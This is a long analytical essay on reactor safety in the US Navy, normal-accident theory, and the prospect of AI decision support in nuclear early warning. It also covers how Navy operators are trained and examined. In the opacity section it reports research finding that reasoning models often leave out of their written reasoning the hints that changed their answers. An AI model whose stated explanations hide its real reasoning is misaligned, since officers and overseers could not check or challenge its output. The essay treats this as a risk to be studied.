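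The comparison is a little unfair to the power companies because it sets the Navy's policy in 2003 against one commercial control room in 1979, and the companies reworked their control rooms after the accident. Fewer alarms wouldn't have corrected the light that misled the operators about the stuck valve, though they might have made the other signs of a leak easier to see.

### Proven designs and worst cases

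Designers at Naval Reactors avoid changing an existing design unless the change has a clear benefit. They treat operating procedures the same way, and the laboratories usually write new ones by marking up those from an earlier project. The programme has still produced many plant designs, each starting from specifications that include the lessons of earlier plants. Rickover also used familiar materials and built land-based prototypes, where his engineers could test a design against the disturbances a ship's plant would face before any ship used it.

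This policy addresses Perrow's other property, interactive complexity. Years of operation can reveal a design's unexpected interactions, and each change may introduce new ones.

Naval Reactors predicts how a plant will behave mainly through tests and deterministic analysis, in which engineers assume that something has gone wrong and calculate whether the plant stays within its limits. In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn gives an example from his time as an engineer there: a core must shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out. Civilian regulators also use probabilistic analysis, which adds up the estimated chances of many sequences of failures.

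The Navy's main safety analysis covers two broad problems, too much power and too little cooling. Its scenarios come from operating experience and guidance for civilian plants, and several groups analyse the design separately. But a deterministic analysis can only test failures that somebody has thought of, and nobody had planned for the combination at Three Mile Island. Margins help because they don't depend on guessing the cause. A core that can go longer without cooling is safer whether a pump, a valve or a person is at fault. Rickover justified margins as an allowance for "unknown and unforeseen effects".

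### Are naval reactors tightly coupled?

NASA's comparison of naval reactors with the Space Shuttle is the most direct evidence on whether reactor design gives operators time. It describes failures in naval reactors as "highly unlikely to lead quickly and directly to major damage". It describes failures in the Shuttle, and in submarines as a whole, as "more tightly coupled", with less time to respond. The Navy helped to write the comparison, so it isn't independent, but it fits the physics of small cores that usually run at low power.

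If this account is accurate, naval reactors have at most one of Perrow's two dangerous properties, and their clean record is roughly what his theory predicts.

The Navy's experience counts partly against Perrow, because it suggests that careful design can take a reactor out of the category he considers dangerous. K-19, a Soviet submarine without backup cooling, shows the risk of leaving a defence out. How much time a crew has depends partly on which defences the designers were willing to pay for.

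The rest of the submarine is a harder test of Perrow's theory, because seawater under pressure floods a compartment quickly and designers can't change that hazard as they can change a reactor. The fall in submarine losses since SUBSAFE began is therefore better evidence against Perrow than the reactor record is, although the fall came partly from hardware changes that gave crews a better chance of recovering.

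### Reliability and safety

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make the same objection to the cases the Berkeley group studied. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them and keep aircraft far apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues conclude that these systems are loosely coupled, and that their safety supports Perrow's theory.

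They also deny that the systems are interactively complex. As evidence, they quote Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, two of the high-reliability researchers, who wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Perrow was writing about systems that nobody understands that well, such as the Shuttle. It had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or remove a vital backup, and more than 3,000 waivers let it fly with problems that engineers hadn't fully resolved.

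But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a remedy. He was right that backups can cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or loosening its coupling, which is close to what Rickover recommended in 1979.

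Their other main criticism is that high-reliability theory confuses reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm, and it can be unsafe even when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines, as its designers had specified. An operator can also be unreliable but safe, for example by ignoring a bad procedure to prevent an accident.

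The reactor shutdown on *Thresher* would have counted as a success if judged by its effect on the reactor alone, but it helped to sink the submarine.

The high-reliability theorists have two replies. La Porte and Consolini add, in the same sentence, that these people fear being lulled into thinking they have prepared for everything. Rochlin's criteria for these organisations include having technology too complex to manage entirely by plan. But neither reply shows that the systems are tightly coupled, and a carrier's freedom to delay landings suggests otherwise.

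A better reply is that a system stays loosely coupled only if people keep it that way. Controllers can let aircraft fly closer together, and a navy can accept a lighter reactor or leave a broken spare unrepaired. Refusing to do these things for decades takes a disciplined organisation. Dulac and colleagues themselves say that others should copy many aspects of the carriers' safety culture. This leaves a narrower argument, that good organisations may prevent accidents largely by keeping their technology forgiving. That is less useful to an organisation whose technology can't be made forgiving.

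### Other explanations

Money is one possible explanation for the Navy's reactor safety record. Naval Reactors can pay for safety margins and spares, and it pays its main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra for cutting corners to finish early. But the Shuttle programme was expensive too, and its budget depended on flying often. Funding probably improves safety most when the people making safety decisions don't have to keep earning it.

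The Navy's needs have also been stable, because its reactors have had the same basic job since 1955. Dulac and colleagues note that in peacetime the Navy can keep a submarine in port until it is safe to sail. The need to keep missile submarines on patrol limits that freedom, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The programme also has more influence over its suppliers than most buyers do. In 2003 it depended on 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which did a large part of their business with the nuclear Navy, and its two laboratories did no unrelated work. Suppliers that rely so heavily on one customer have good reason to meet its strict standards, and their staff build up knowledge that they don't need to relearn for each order.

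The similarity of the plants probably also helps, but the Navy runs about as many reactors as all the American power companies together. Rickover was responsible for 153 in 1979, and he said his engineers applied what they learned from one plant to all of them. A single owner with one set of specifications can do this far more easily than dozens of companies with different plants.

Rickover rejected any attempt to pick out one cause. He told the subcommittee about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down. The admiral asked him for a copy of a single procedure for finding faulty equipment, but it didn't solve the problem. Rickover may well have been right that the parts only work together, but this is hard to test, since he could blame any failed imitation on whatever it had left out. Together, the rival explanations suggest that the Navy could design cautiously for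 reasons that had little to do with its crews' habits.

### A safe place to stop

When operators don't understand what a reactor is doing, a good default is to shut it down, keep cooling the core and work out the cause afterwards. This may endanger a submerged boat, but it makes the reactor itself safer.

Officers who see signs of a missile attack have no equivalent. They may have only minutes to find out whether the attack is real. If they wait and it is real, their country may lose some of its forces or leaders, but launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back. Hidden submarines reduce the pressure to launch quickly, because they could still retaliate after an attack, but they don't lengthen the incoming missiles' flight time.

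## AI in nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the military's name for the sensors, people, procedures and communication links a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. The new element is AI decision support, software built on learned models that sorts, combines or interprets information for the person making the decision.

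### From the sensor to the President

An intercontinental missile flies for about 20 to 30 minutes, according to Fox News' *New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster*. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in perhaps half that time.

Infrared satellites detect a launch first, usually within about a minute, from the heat of the rocket's flame. They lose the missile when its engines burn out a few minutes later. Ground radars pick it up once it rises above their horizon, roughly ten minutes into a flight from Russia. The military wants both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before it treats the attack as confirmed, because something that causes a false alarm in an infrared satellite, such as sunlight on high cloud, is unlikely to cause one in a radar as well.

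Several commands share the work of nuclear warning, whereas Naval Reactors does not divide its work this way. U.S. Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses the data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* from October 2025, when Correll was the nominee to lead U.S. Strategic Command. Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly with Canada, warns of attack on the continent.

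The officers on duty then have to say how confident they are that the attack is real. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying command systems, said they must do this within about three minutes of the first sensor data. If the warning holds up, they call a conference. Cold War procedure had three levels of conference: one for the duty officers of the main command posts, one that added senior commanders, and one that brought in the President.

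Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope. That is far less than the incoming missiles' flight time because a President who wants to launch the land-based missiles before they are hit must leave time to send and carry out the order. A President who is willing to wait and rely on the submarines has much longer to decide.

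| Step | Published time | State of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites see the launch | About 1 minute after launch | In development, in the software that handles satellite data |
| Radars track the missile | About 10 minutes after launch from Russia | In development, to weed out false tracks |
| Computers fuse the data | Pentagon target of 2 to 5 seconds for a new tool | Pentagon asked for proposals in September 2026 |
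| Duty officers judge the warning | About 3 minutes from first data | Proposed |
| Commanders confer and brief the President | No official figure | Proposed |
| President decides | About 6 minutes, by Reagan's account | Policy requires a human |

### What is documented

The best-documented uses of AI are early in the warning and command chain. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Warning systems are already semi-automated, so the software would replace or refine one of several automatic filters, and human operators would still interpret the tracks that passed.

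A few years earlier Raytheon, another contractor, was building AI into a new ground system for warning satellites under a $197 million contract. Its chief engineer on the programme told Fox News that the system would have "deterministic" and "non-deterministic" AI. She said the deterministic AI would check incoming data against a database of known patterns. She was describing her company's plans, which are weaker evidence than a system in service.

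In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, find patterns that human analysts would miss, and produce "confidence-scored alerts". It should be able to send the alerts to an analyst who acts on them, to a person who only supervises, or directly into an automated process. The unit invited both foreign and domestic companies to apply, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Wants AI System to Understand and Predict Space Threats*.

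Agahi discusses this project as part of nuclear early warning. This is a reasonable inference because the same satellites and radars feed both early warning and missile defence, but neither news report mentions nuclear command. The required speed also points towards missile defence, since a five-second delay matters far more to an interceptor than to a President with six minutes to decide.

Senior officers at Strategic Command often talk about AI but rarely say what it would do. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, said in October 2024 that advanced AI would give "decision advantage" and help to integrate conventional and nuclear forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He also wanted a human decision in the loop. Correll, his successor, told the command's symposium in summer 2026 that the Pentagon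 was modernising nuclear command and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. He listed these separately, so his words don't establish that AI is going into nuclear command. Before his confirmation the previous year, senators sent him 11 written questions specifically about nuclear command, control and communications. Neither those questions nor his answers mentioned AI.

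Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who had written about nuclear AI in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their only nuclear example was cybersecurity for the command network, a defensive task quite separate from warning.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* criticizes the use of AI in "left of launch" operations, which try to predict or stop a missile launch before it happens. Its main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, whose software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about, since a daily prediction that a given country won't fire a missile will nearly always be right. The article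 infers from contracts and officers' statements that such tools are coming to the nuclear arsenal. This may be true, but the contracts don't show it.

Missile defence could bring automation close to the warning chain without automating any nuclear weapon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May 2026 that the planned Golden Dome defence has "an autonomous element", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He hoped that a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. That would leave commanders no time to confer, so if the software mistook a Chinese satellite launch for an attack, the United States might shoot at the rocket before any officer had judged the warning.

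### The rules

In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed a similar pledge the same year. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon officials found the idea strange. But the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included a pledge to keep a human "in the loop" at every step "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later that year.

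In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, describes this as a simple, limited statement that he wouldn't call an agreement. Each government included the same sentence in its account of the meeting, with no means of verifying compliance.

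Congress put a version into law the following month. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a President's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. The section is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A 2023 bill to forbid spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control had not passed.

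The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). One section sets up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast and plan for very advanced AI, which Lawfare takes to include systems that could do most human jobs. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee drafted one section on deploying AI models rapidly and another on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. A Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Outside groups are pressing for tighter ones, as in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Michael told senators that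 the existing directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

These rules leave the order to use nuclear weapons with humans, and nobody in the American government had seriously proposed giving it to a machine. They put far fewer limits on decision support. The US-China sentence covers only the decision itself, so either country could let software do all the warning and analysis without violating it. The 2022 pledge goes further, because "informing" the President covers the warning. But the review doesn't define which actions are critical, or what the human has to be able to do. An officer who reads "attack, 99 percent" on a screen and passes it on is in the loop, even if the officer has no way to find out whether the screen is wrong.

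### Ways of being opaque

A model is opaque if neither its users nor its engineers can trace its output to reasons they can check. Opacity has several causes, and some are much easier to fix than others.

The most basic reason a learned model is opaque is that nobody wrote its rules. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the line that raised an alarm, such as one that compares an object's brightness with a fixed limit. A learned model instead has weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A small classifier may have thousands of weights, and a large language model has many billions. Engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to say why a particular event scored high.

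Secrecy also makes a warning model hard to check. The launch recordings used to train it would be classified, so most outside experts could never examine them, though inspectors with clearances could. A harder problem is that nobody has recordings of a nuclear missile attack. The examples of attacks have to come from tests and simulations, and a checker would need to know how the simulations were made.

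A company may also keep its model closed, giving the military access to the outputs but not to the weights or the details of training, and may later change the model in an update. Naval Reactors has enough leverage over its suppliers to refuse such terms, but the military may have less leverage over the big AI companies because they have many other customers.

A model's explanation of its answer doesn't always match the computation that produced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models may do better.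 But an officer who asks such a model to explain its answer will get a fluent explanation and can't tell from that alone whether it gives the real reason.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Engineers often explain their decisions with heat maps that highlight the part of the picture that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still drew nearly the same map. Those maps can't have depended much on what the model had learned.

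How easily an AI system can be checked also depends on the kind of model. A sensor classifier takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a number. It may be impossible to say why it gave that number, but engineers can run it on thousands of recorded events and count its mistakes. A language model that summarises reports has no such simple error rate. Its summary can omit the one report that casts doubt on the rest, or present a guess as fact, and still read well. The Raytheon engineer's "deterministic" AI is easier to check than either, at least in principle, because an operator can look at the stored pattern that an event matched. The Defense Innovation Unit wants one system to handle both radar data and written intelligence reports, which would combine the classifier's job with the summariser's.

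### A model that scores suspected launches

A simple invented example makes the problem of rare attacks easier to see. Suppose a model scores every suspected launch that the sensors report and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. All the numbers here are made up:

- The sensors report 1,000 harmless events a year, such as missile tests, space launches and faults in the equipment.
- The model wrongly raises an alarm for 1 in 10,000 of them.
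- It detects 99 percent of real attacks.
- The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000.

The model would be very accurate by most standards. It would produce 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 false alarms a year, or one every ten years, and 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 true alarms a year, or about one every thousand years. So the chance that a given alarm is real is 0.00099 ÷ (0.1 + 0.00099), or about 1 in 100.

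The officer's screen might show 99.99 percent confidence for an alarm that has a 1 percent chance of being real. Engineers could easily train a warning model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, because it would learn little from data with almost no attacks. In that balanced training set, an alarm would mean an attack 99.99 percent of the time, and a model calibrated to it would display that figure. A "confidence-scored alert" is useful only to someone who knows what mix of events the score is based on.

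Political context also changes how likely an alarm is to be real. Imagine a crisis in which the chance of attack within the week is 1 in 100 and the sensors report 20 harmless events. The same model's false alarms would then average 0.002 for the week and its true alarms 0.0099, so an alarm would be real about five times in six. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a genuine threat, which takes an understanding of the political and military background that the software may lack. In a real crisis the other side would probably also move forces and hold exercises in ways the model hadn't seen, so its error rate would be less certain just when people relied on it most.

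An alarm is much more likely to be real if an independent check confirms it. Suppose 1 in 100 of the model's alarms is real, and a separate radar would wrongly confirm 1 in 100 of the false ones and nearly always confirm a real attack. An alarm from both would then be real about half the time. This gain depends on the radar and the model being independent. If the same software processes the satellite and radar data, or if the radar crew has already seen the model's score, one mistake could produce both alarms.

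### Would AI help?

Any warning system, including one run entirely by people, will produce mostly false alarms when attacks are very rare. The model should therefore be compared with the system it replaces, not rejected just because 99 of 100 alarms would be false. If today's filters let through one serious false alarm a year (another invented figure), the model would cut that number by 90%, and the President would be woken by false alarms less often.

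Supporters of AI in early warning propose several uses for it. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot unusual readings from a broken sensor, which would be valuable because technical faults have caused several false alarms. It could also process more satellite, radar and intelligence data in a few minutes than analysts can. McGuire thinks it "profoundly wrong" to want no AI anywhere in nuclear command, control and communications, and expects it to be hugely beneficial to early warning, but he thinks the President must make the decisions. Officials at Rhombus, which makes such software, claim that it once helped to calm a stand-off between India and Pakistan. By their account, it picked up activity at Pakistan's bases that India might otherwise have misread as a step towards nuclear war.

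The argument that AI would give commanders more time is weaker than it looks. Software can shorten the initial sorting, but most of the minutes go to people reaching agreement and to missiles in flight, and AI doesn't change the flight time. Any time saved may also be lost. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that Correll warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use AI to speed up cyberattacks and targeting in ways that compress decision timelines and raise the risk of escalation. Commanders who can get an answer in ten seconds may also build that speed into their plans, which would leave them no spare time.

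In the conventional war against Iran in 2026, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, which made targeting much faster. Agahi cites the strike of 28 February on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. Officers judging a missile warning usually have less time to check than officers choosing targets.

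The disagreement is largely about where in the warning process the model is used. An opaque model can be useful for filtering out obvious noise before people look at the data, provided that it rarely discards a real launch and that the radars offer another chance to catch one. Using an opaque model to tell a commander what the remaining evidence means is much harder to defend, because he has no good way to challenge its interpretation. People accept machine output without checking it more often than they should, a tendency called automation bias, and a commander with three minutes has little time to resist it.

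### Earlier attempts to borrow from high-reliability organisations

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, connected AI to this literature in a short paper, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). AI systems are always used within human organisations. In high-risk work, he argued, the people and the software together have to function as a high-reliability organisation, because better software won't make up for careless use. He also applied the habits of attention that Weick and his colleagues had described to the AI system itself. He argued that it should watch for anomalies and near misses, including in its own behaviour, and help the people around it understand what is going on.

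Police use of face recognition was one of his examples. South Wales Police had published results showing that about nine in ten alerts in its early deployments were false. Officers can manage this if they stop to check each match, but they will keep detaining the wrong people if they treat every match as correct. The arithmetic is the same as in the launch example, though an officer who is unsure can check by asking the person's name.

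Dietterich's proposal is a good list of what an AI member of a careful team would have to do, but most of the items were still research goals in 2018. For example, a model has to detect when it nearly failed in order to report its own near misses, and if the model is opaque, its engineers have few ways to check whether those reports are right.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, was more doubtful in *Army of None* (2018). He compared two automated defence systems. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Navy's Aegis warships can also fire automatically, but their crews put a lot of effort into deciding in advance which automatic modes to allow, testing those settings and making sure the captain understands them. Scharre thought the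 Aegis crews and SUBSAFE showed that a military organisation can manage dangerous and complicated technology well.

He did not think this would make fully autonomous weapons safe. High-reliability organisations learn by constantly practising in the conditions they will face, but wars are rare, confusing and fought against people who are trying to cause surprises. These organisations also depend on people who notice that something is wrong and depart from the plan, which a machine acting alone cannot be relied on to do.

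His objection applies to nuclear warning with some force. Warning crews get plenty of practice with harmless events, because tests and space launches are frequent. But they have never seen a real nuclear attack, and the records used to train a model contain none. A reactor operator, by contrast, can see the plant respond to every order he gives.

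## Selection, training and examination

Reactor operators can learn from a plant's response only if they know enough to interpret it, so the Navy spends more than a year preparing them before they join a ship. Nearly all of them are tested or interviewed, study theory in a classroom, train on a working reactor at a training site, and then qualify again on a particular ship. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program dates this training to July 1952, when the first crew of *Nautilus* began lessons.

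### Choosing the operators

In the summer after Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared its own rules for operators with the Navy's. Denton (1979) reports in *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs* that enlisted recruits needed a high-school diploma, a year of algebra, and high scores on both the armed forces' general aptitude test and a separate test for the nuclear field. The commission left hiring to the power companies, whereas Naval Reactors helped choose everyone who would run its plants.

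NASA reported in 2003 that at least two senior engineers interviewed each applicant to become a nuclear Navy officer, and that the Director of Naval Reactors, a four-star admiral, then personally interviewed every applicant and made the final decision.

A former deputy manager at Naval Reactors, who assembled the interviewers' reports for Rickover from 1960 to 1963, described the interviews for the U.S. Naval Institute. Three experienced staff members each interviewed the candidate and wrote an assessment, and Rickover didn't let them compare notes until they had finished writing. They tried to work out whether good grades came from hard work, a good memory or an ability to think logically. They cared about logic because an operator might have to reason through an emergency that nobody had described to him.

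The Navy's personnel bureau once proposed an officer with uniformly outstanding written evaluations as a future second-in-command of the carrier *Enterprise*. All three interviewers found him dull and unimaginative. The deputy manager telephoned the captain who had rated him outstanding, and the captain admitted that he hadn't observed the officer enough and didn't think much of what he had seen. The captain had assumed the officer must have been good to get his job, and hadn't wanted to spoil the officer's record.

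This is good evidence that the Navy's paper evaluations were weak, but not that Rickover's interviews were accurate. The Navy never admitted a group of rejected candidates to see how they would do. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Paul Sackett and colleagues, 2022), a review of decades of hiring research, found that unstructured interviews predict job performance much less well than structured ones, and Rickover's were famously unpredictable. Because the Navy selects and trains so carefully, we can't tell from its record how much each contributes.

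### Classroom, reactor, ship

Enlisted recruits first learn a trade, such as electrical or mechanical work, in a 12- to 18-week course, according to the South Carolina Department of Commerce. They then spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School near Charleston, South Carolina, where about 400 students start every eight weeks. Enlisted students study thermodynamics, reactor principles and radiation at first-year college level, and officers study these and other subjects at graduate level.

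In 1979 the school's course took about 700 classroom hours. Students took a quiz every week, a two-hour examination about every ten days and a four-hour final. Instructors had to pass oral boards and give a trial lecture before they could teach, and they took a written examination every year.

After the school, students train for another 24 weeks on a real reactor. Most go to the moored training ships at Charleston, and others to a land-based plant in upstate New York. The New York site recently resumed training students after a gap of seven and a half years, during which workers refuelled its reactor, and it has since certified more than 200 operators, according to DVIDS's *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command*.

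Denton describes how this stage worked in 1979. A student ran the equipment while a qualified instructor stood beside him, stayed responsible for it, and stopped him if he began to make a mistake. Instructors graded each watch (a spell on duty) and didn't count the unsatisfactory ones. At the end, the student went before a three-person board, with one member from Naval Reactors' field office, and took a final written examination of about four hours.

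After this training, new arrivals on a ship must qualify again from the beginning on its reactor plant before they may operate it. Every officer must pass an examination set by Naval Reactors headquarters before serving as an engineering officer, and must complete a headquarters course in how the plants work before commanding a nuclear-powered ship.

In some respects, civilian training matched or exceeded the Navy's. Licensed civilian operators had to know every system in the plant, while enlisted sailors needed detailed knowledge only of the equipment they worked on, and only officers qualified on all of it. Both the Navy and the civilian industry required operators to requalify every two years. The clearest differences were in who chose the trainees and in emergency practice. Civilian operators could meet the commission's rules by talking through an emergency procedure at the control panel,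 though many also used simulators, whereas Navy crews practised on their own plants as far as they safely could.

### Staying qualified

Skills fade without use, so qualification in the Navy can lapse. In 1979 the officer in charge of a reactor watch had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month. If he missed them, he came off the qualified list until he had done extra training. By 2003, most ships gave every nuclear operator a written examination at least once a month. Crews also practise handling equipment failures and emergencies, which the Navy calls casualties. Every two years, each operator must pass another written examination and sometimes an oral board. The captain, the second-in-command and the engineering officer are exempt, but they oversee the programme and teach much of it.

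Each year an outside team, the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board, comes aboard for two or three days to conduct an Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. The board has four to seven members, including one or two former commanding officers. It gives the whole engineering department a written test, interviews selected sailors and watches the crew handle staged emergencies. It also reviews the department's records, maintenance and cleanliness, and how well the crew finds its own faults.

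The examiners tell the captain what they found, then report to both the command in charge of the ship and Naval Reactors headquarters, whose director sets the standards. An operational commander who needs the ship at sea therefore can't hide a bad result from the engineers responsible for the reactor. The main weakness is that a crew can prepare for an annual inspection, so the examiners may see the ship at its best.

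### Knowing why

Rickover held that operators must know why they take an action as well as what to do. The U.S. Navy's *CNO, MCPON Visit Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston* (2026) repeats the principle in almost the same words. In a self-regulating core, reactor power rises by itself when the ship speeds up. A sailor who had memorised only the steps for changing power might take this for a fault and interfere. One who understands the physics would expect the rise and worry if it didn't happen.

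The operators at Three Mile Island had the opposite kind of preparation from the Navy's. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average on their licensing examinations, but that their training was inadequate for the accident. Instructors had given little attention to how a reactor works. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass the examination on his average score. The simulator couldn't show the water level rising while pressure fell, the combination that misled the operators during the accident.

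The accident at Three Mile Island is weak evidence in favour of Navy training, because all four operators on duty when it began had served in the Navy's nuclear programme. Their civilian training had taught them to avoid letting the tank with the water gauge fill completely, and they followed that rule while the core lost its cooling water. Their Navy training may not have carried over to a much larger plant, or a few years of shallower civilian training may have displaced it. We don't know how good these men had been as naval operators, because the company hadn't asked its recruits to release their Navy records.

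### The cheating case of 2014

On 3 February 2014 a sailor at the Charleston training site told his command that colleagues were sharing the answers to a written qualification examination. Admiral John Richardson, the head of Naval Reactors, announced the case the next day, when the Navy thought about 30 people were involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Investigators eventually implicated 78 enlisted sailors and found that the cheating had gone on since at least 2007, CBS News reported.

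The sailors who cheated were experienced operators, some of them seeking to qualify as instructors. The examination was for engineering watch supervisor, a senior enlisted job on the reactor watch. Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, reports that someone probably took a file of past examinations and answer keys between 2004 and 2006. Sailors on one of the training ships then shared it for at least seven years, partly by personal email.

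| Outcome | Sailors |
|---|---|
| Expelled from the nuclear programme | 34 |
| Punishment suspended because their part was small | 2 |
| Cleared by Richardson | 32 |
| Under criminal investigation | 10 |

Richardson also gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the examinations. The investigation found that commanders were not directly at fault, according to TribLive's *Navy boots 34 in cheating scandal*.

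Old answer keys are useful only if examiners reuse questions, and a sailor who has memorised the answers may still not understand the plant. For at least seven years, people could pass by memorising old answers at the site that teaches the whole fleet its standards, and the inspectors didn't notice. One sailor's honesty exposed the cheating. No reactor accident followed, but the plants tolerate enough operator error that they would probably have hidden some weakness in their operators.

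Richardson believed the cheating hadn't spread beyond the one unit, but it wasn't the only such case in the nuclear Navy. In 2011 the Associated Press reported that the Navy had dismissed the captain of the submarine USS *Memphis* after finding that members of his crew had cheated on their nuclear training examinations. In the same winter as the Charleston case, the Air Force implicated at least 92 officers at its missile base in Malmstrom, Montana, in cheating on proficiency tests. Their commanders had come to treat perfect scores as the way to get promoted, although 90 percent was enough to pass. Frequent testing keeps people studying, but it also gives them a reason to cheat when their careers depend on the scores.

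### Control software on USS *John S. McCain*

The rest of the Navy doesn't train people this way, and a collision near Singapore showed what can happen when sailors don't understand the software that runs their ship. Early on 21 August 2017 the conventionally powered destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was entering one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Her crew controlled steering and speed from touch screens. The sailor at the helm was struggling to manage both, so the captain ordered a second sailor to take over speed control.

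According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), the crew unknowingly moved the steering to the second screen along with the speed control. The ship was in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other giving it up. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the controls for the two propellers weren't linked on the screen, so the second sailor slowed only the left one. The ship swung left into the path of the tanker, which hit it about three minutes after the helmsman's report, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

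The steering had worked throughout. The Navy's 2017 report found that several people on the bridge, and the senior officer responsible for training them, lacked a basic knowledge of how to transfer control from one station to another. Some of the sailors on watch were on loan from USS *Antietam*, a cruiser with a different steering system. A nuclear-trained sailor who changed ships would have had to qualify again before operating anything. Surface-ship officers also had far less schooling than nuclear-trained officers. In 2003 the Navy had replaced the months-long classroom course for new surface-ship officers with CD-ROMs to study on board, and it later restored only a shorter classroom course.

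The safety board blamed poor training and procedures and held the Navy's oversight responsible for them, but the screens had also made the mistake easy to make and hard to notice. In 2019 the Navy said it would return to physical throttles on its destroyers. The software's engineers could have explained exactly why the steering moved, so the software wasn't opaque, and a few hours of good instruction would probably have prevented the confusion.

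### What could an examiner ask about an opaque model?

Naval examiners test an operator's "level of knowledge". Much of a similar examination for officers who use the invented launch-scoring model would be easy to write. An officer should know which satellites and radars supply the model, what happens when one of them fails, how to switch the model off, and who has control when two people are using it. *McCain*'s crew couldn't have answered similar questions about their ship's steering controls. The officer should also be able to explain, with simple arithmetic, why an alarm can be probably false even when the model gives it a score of 99.99 percent.

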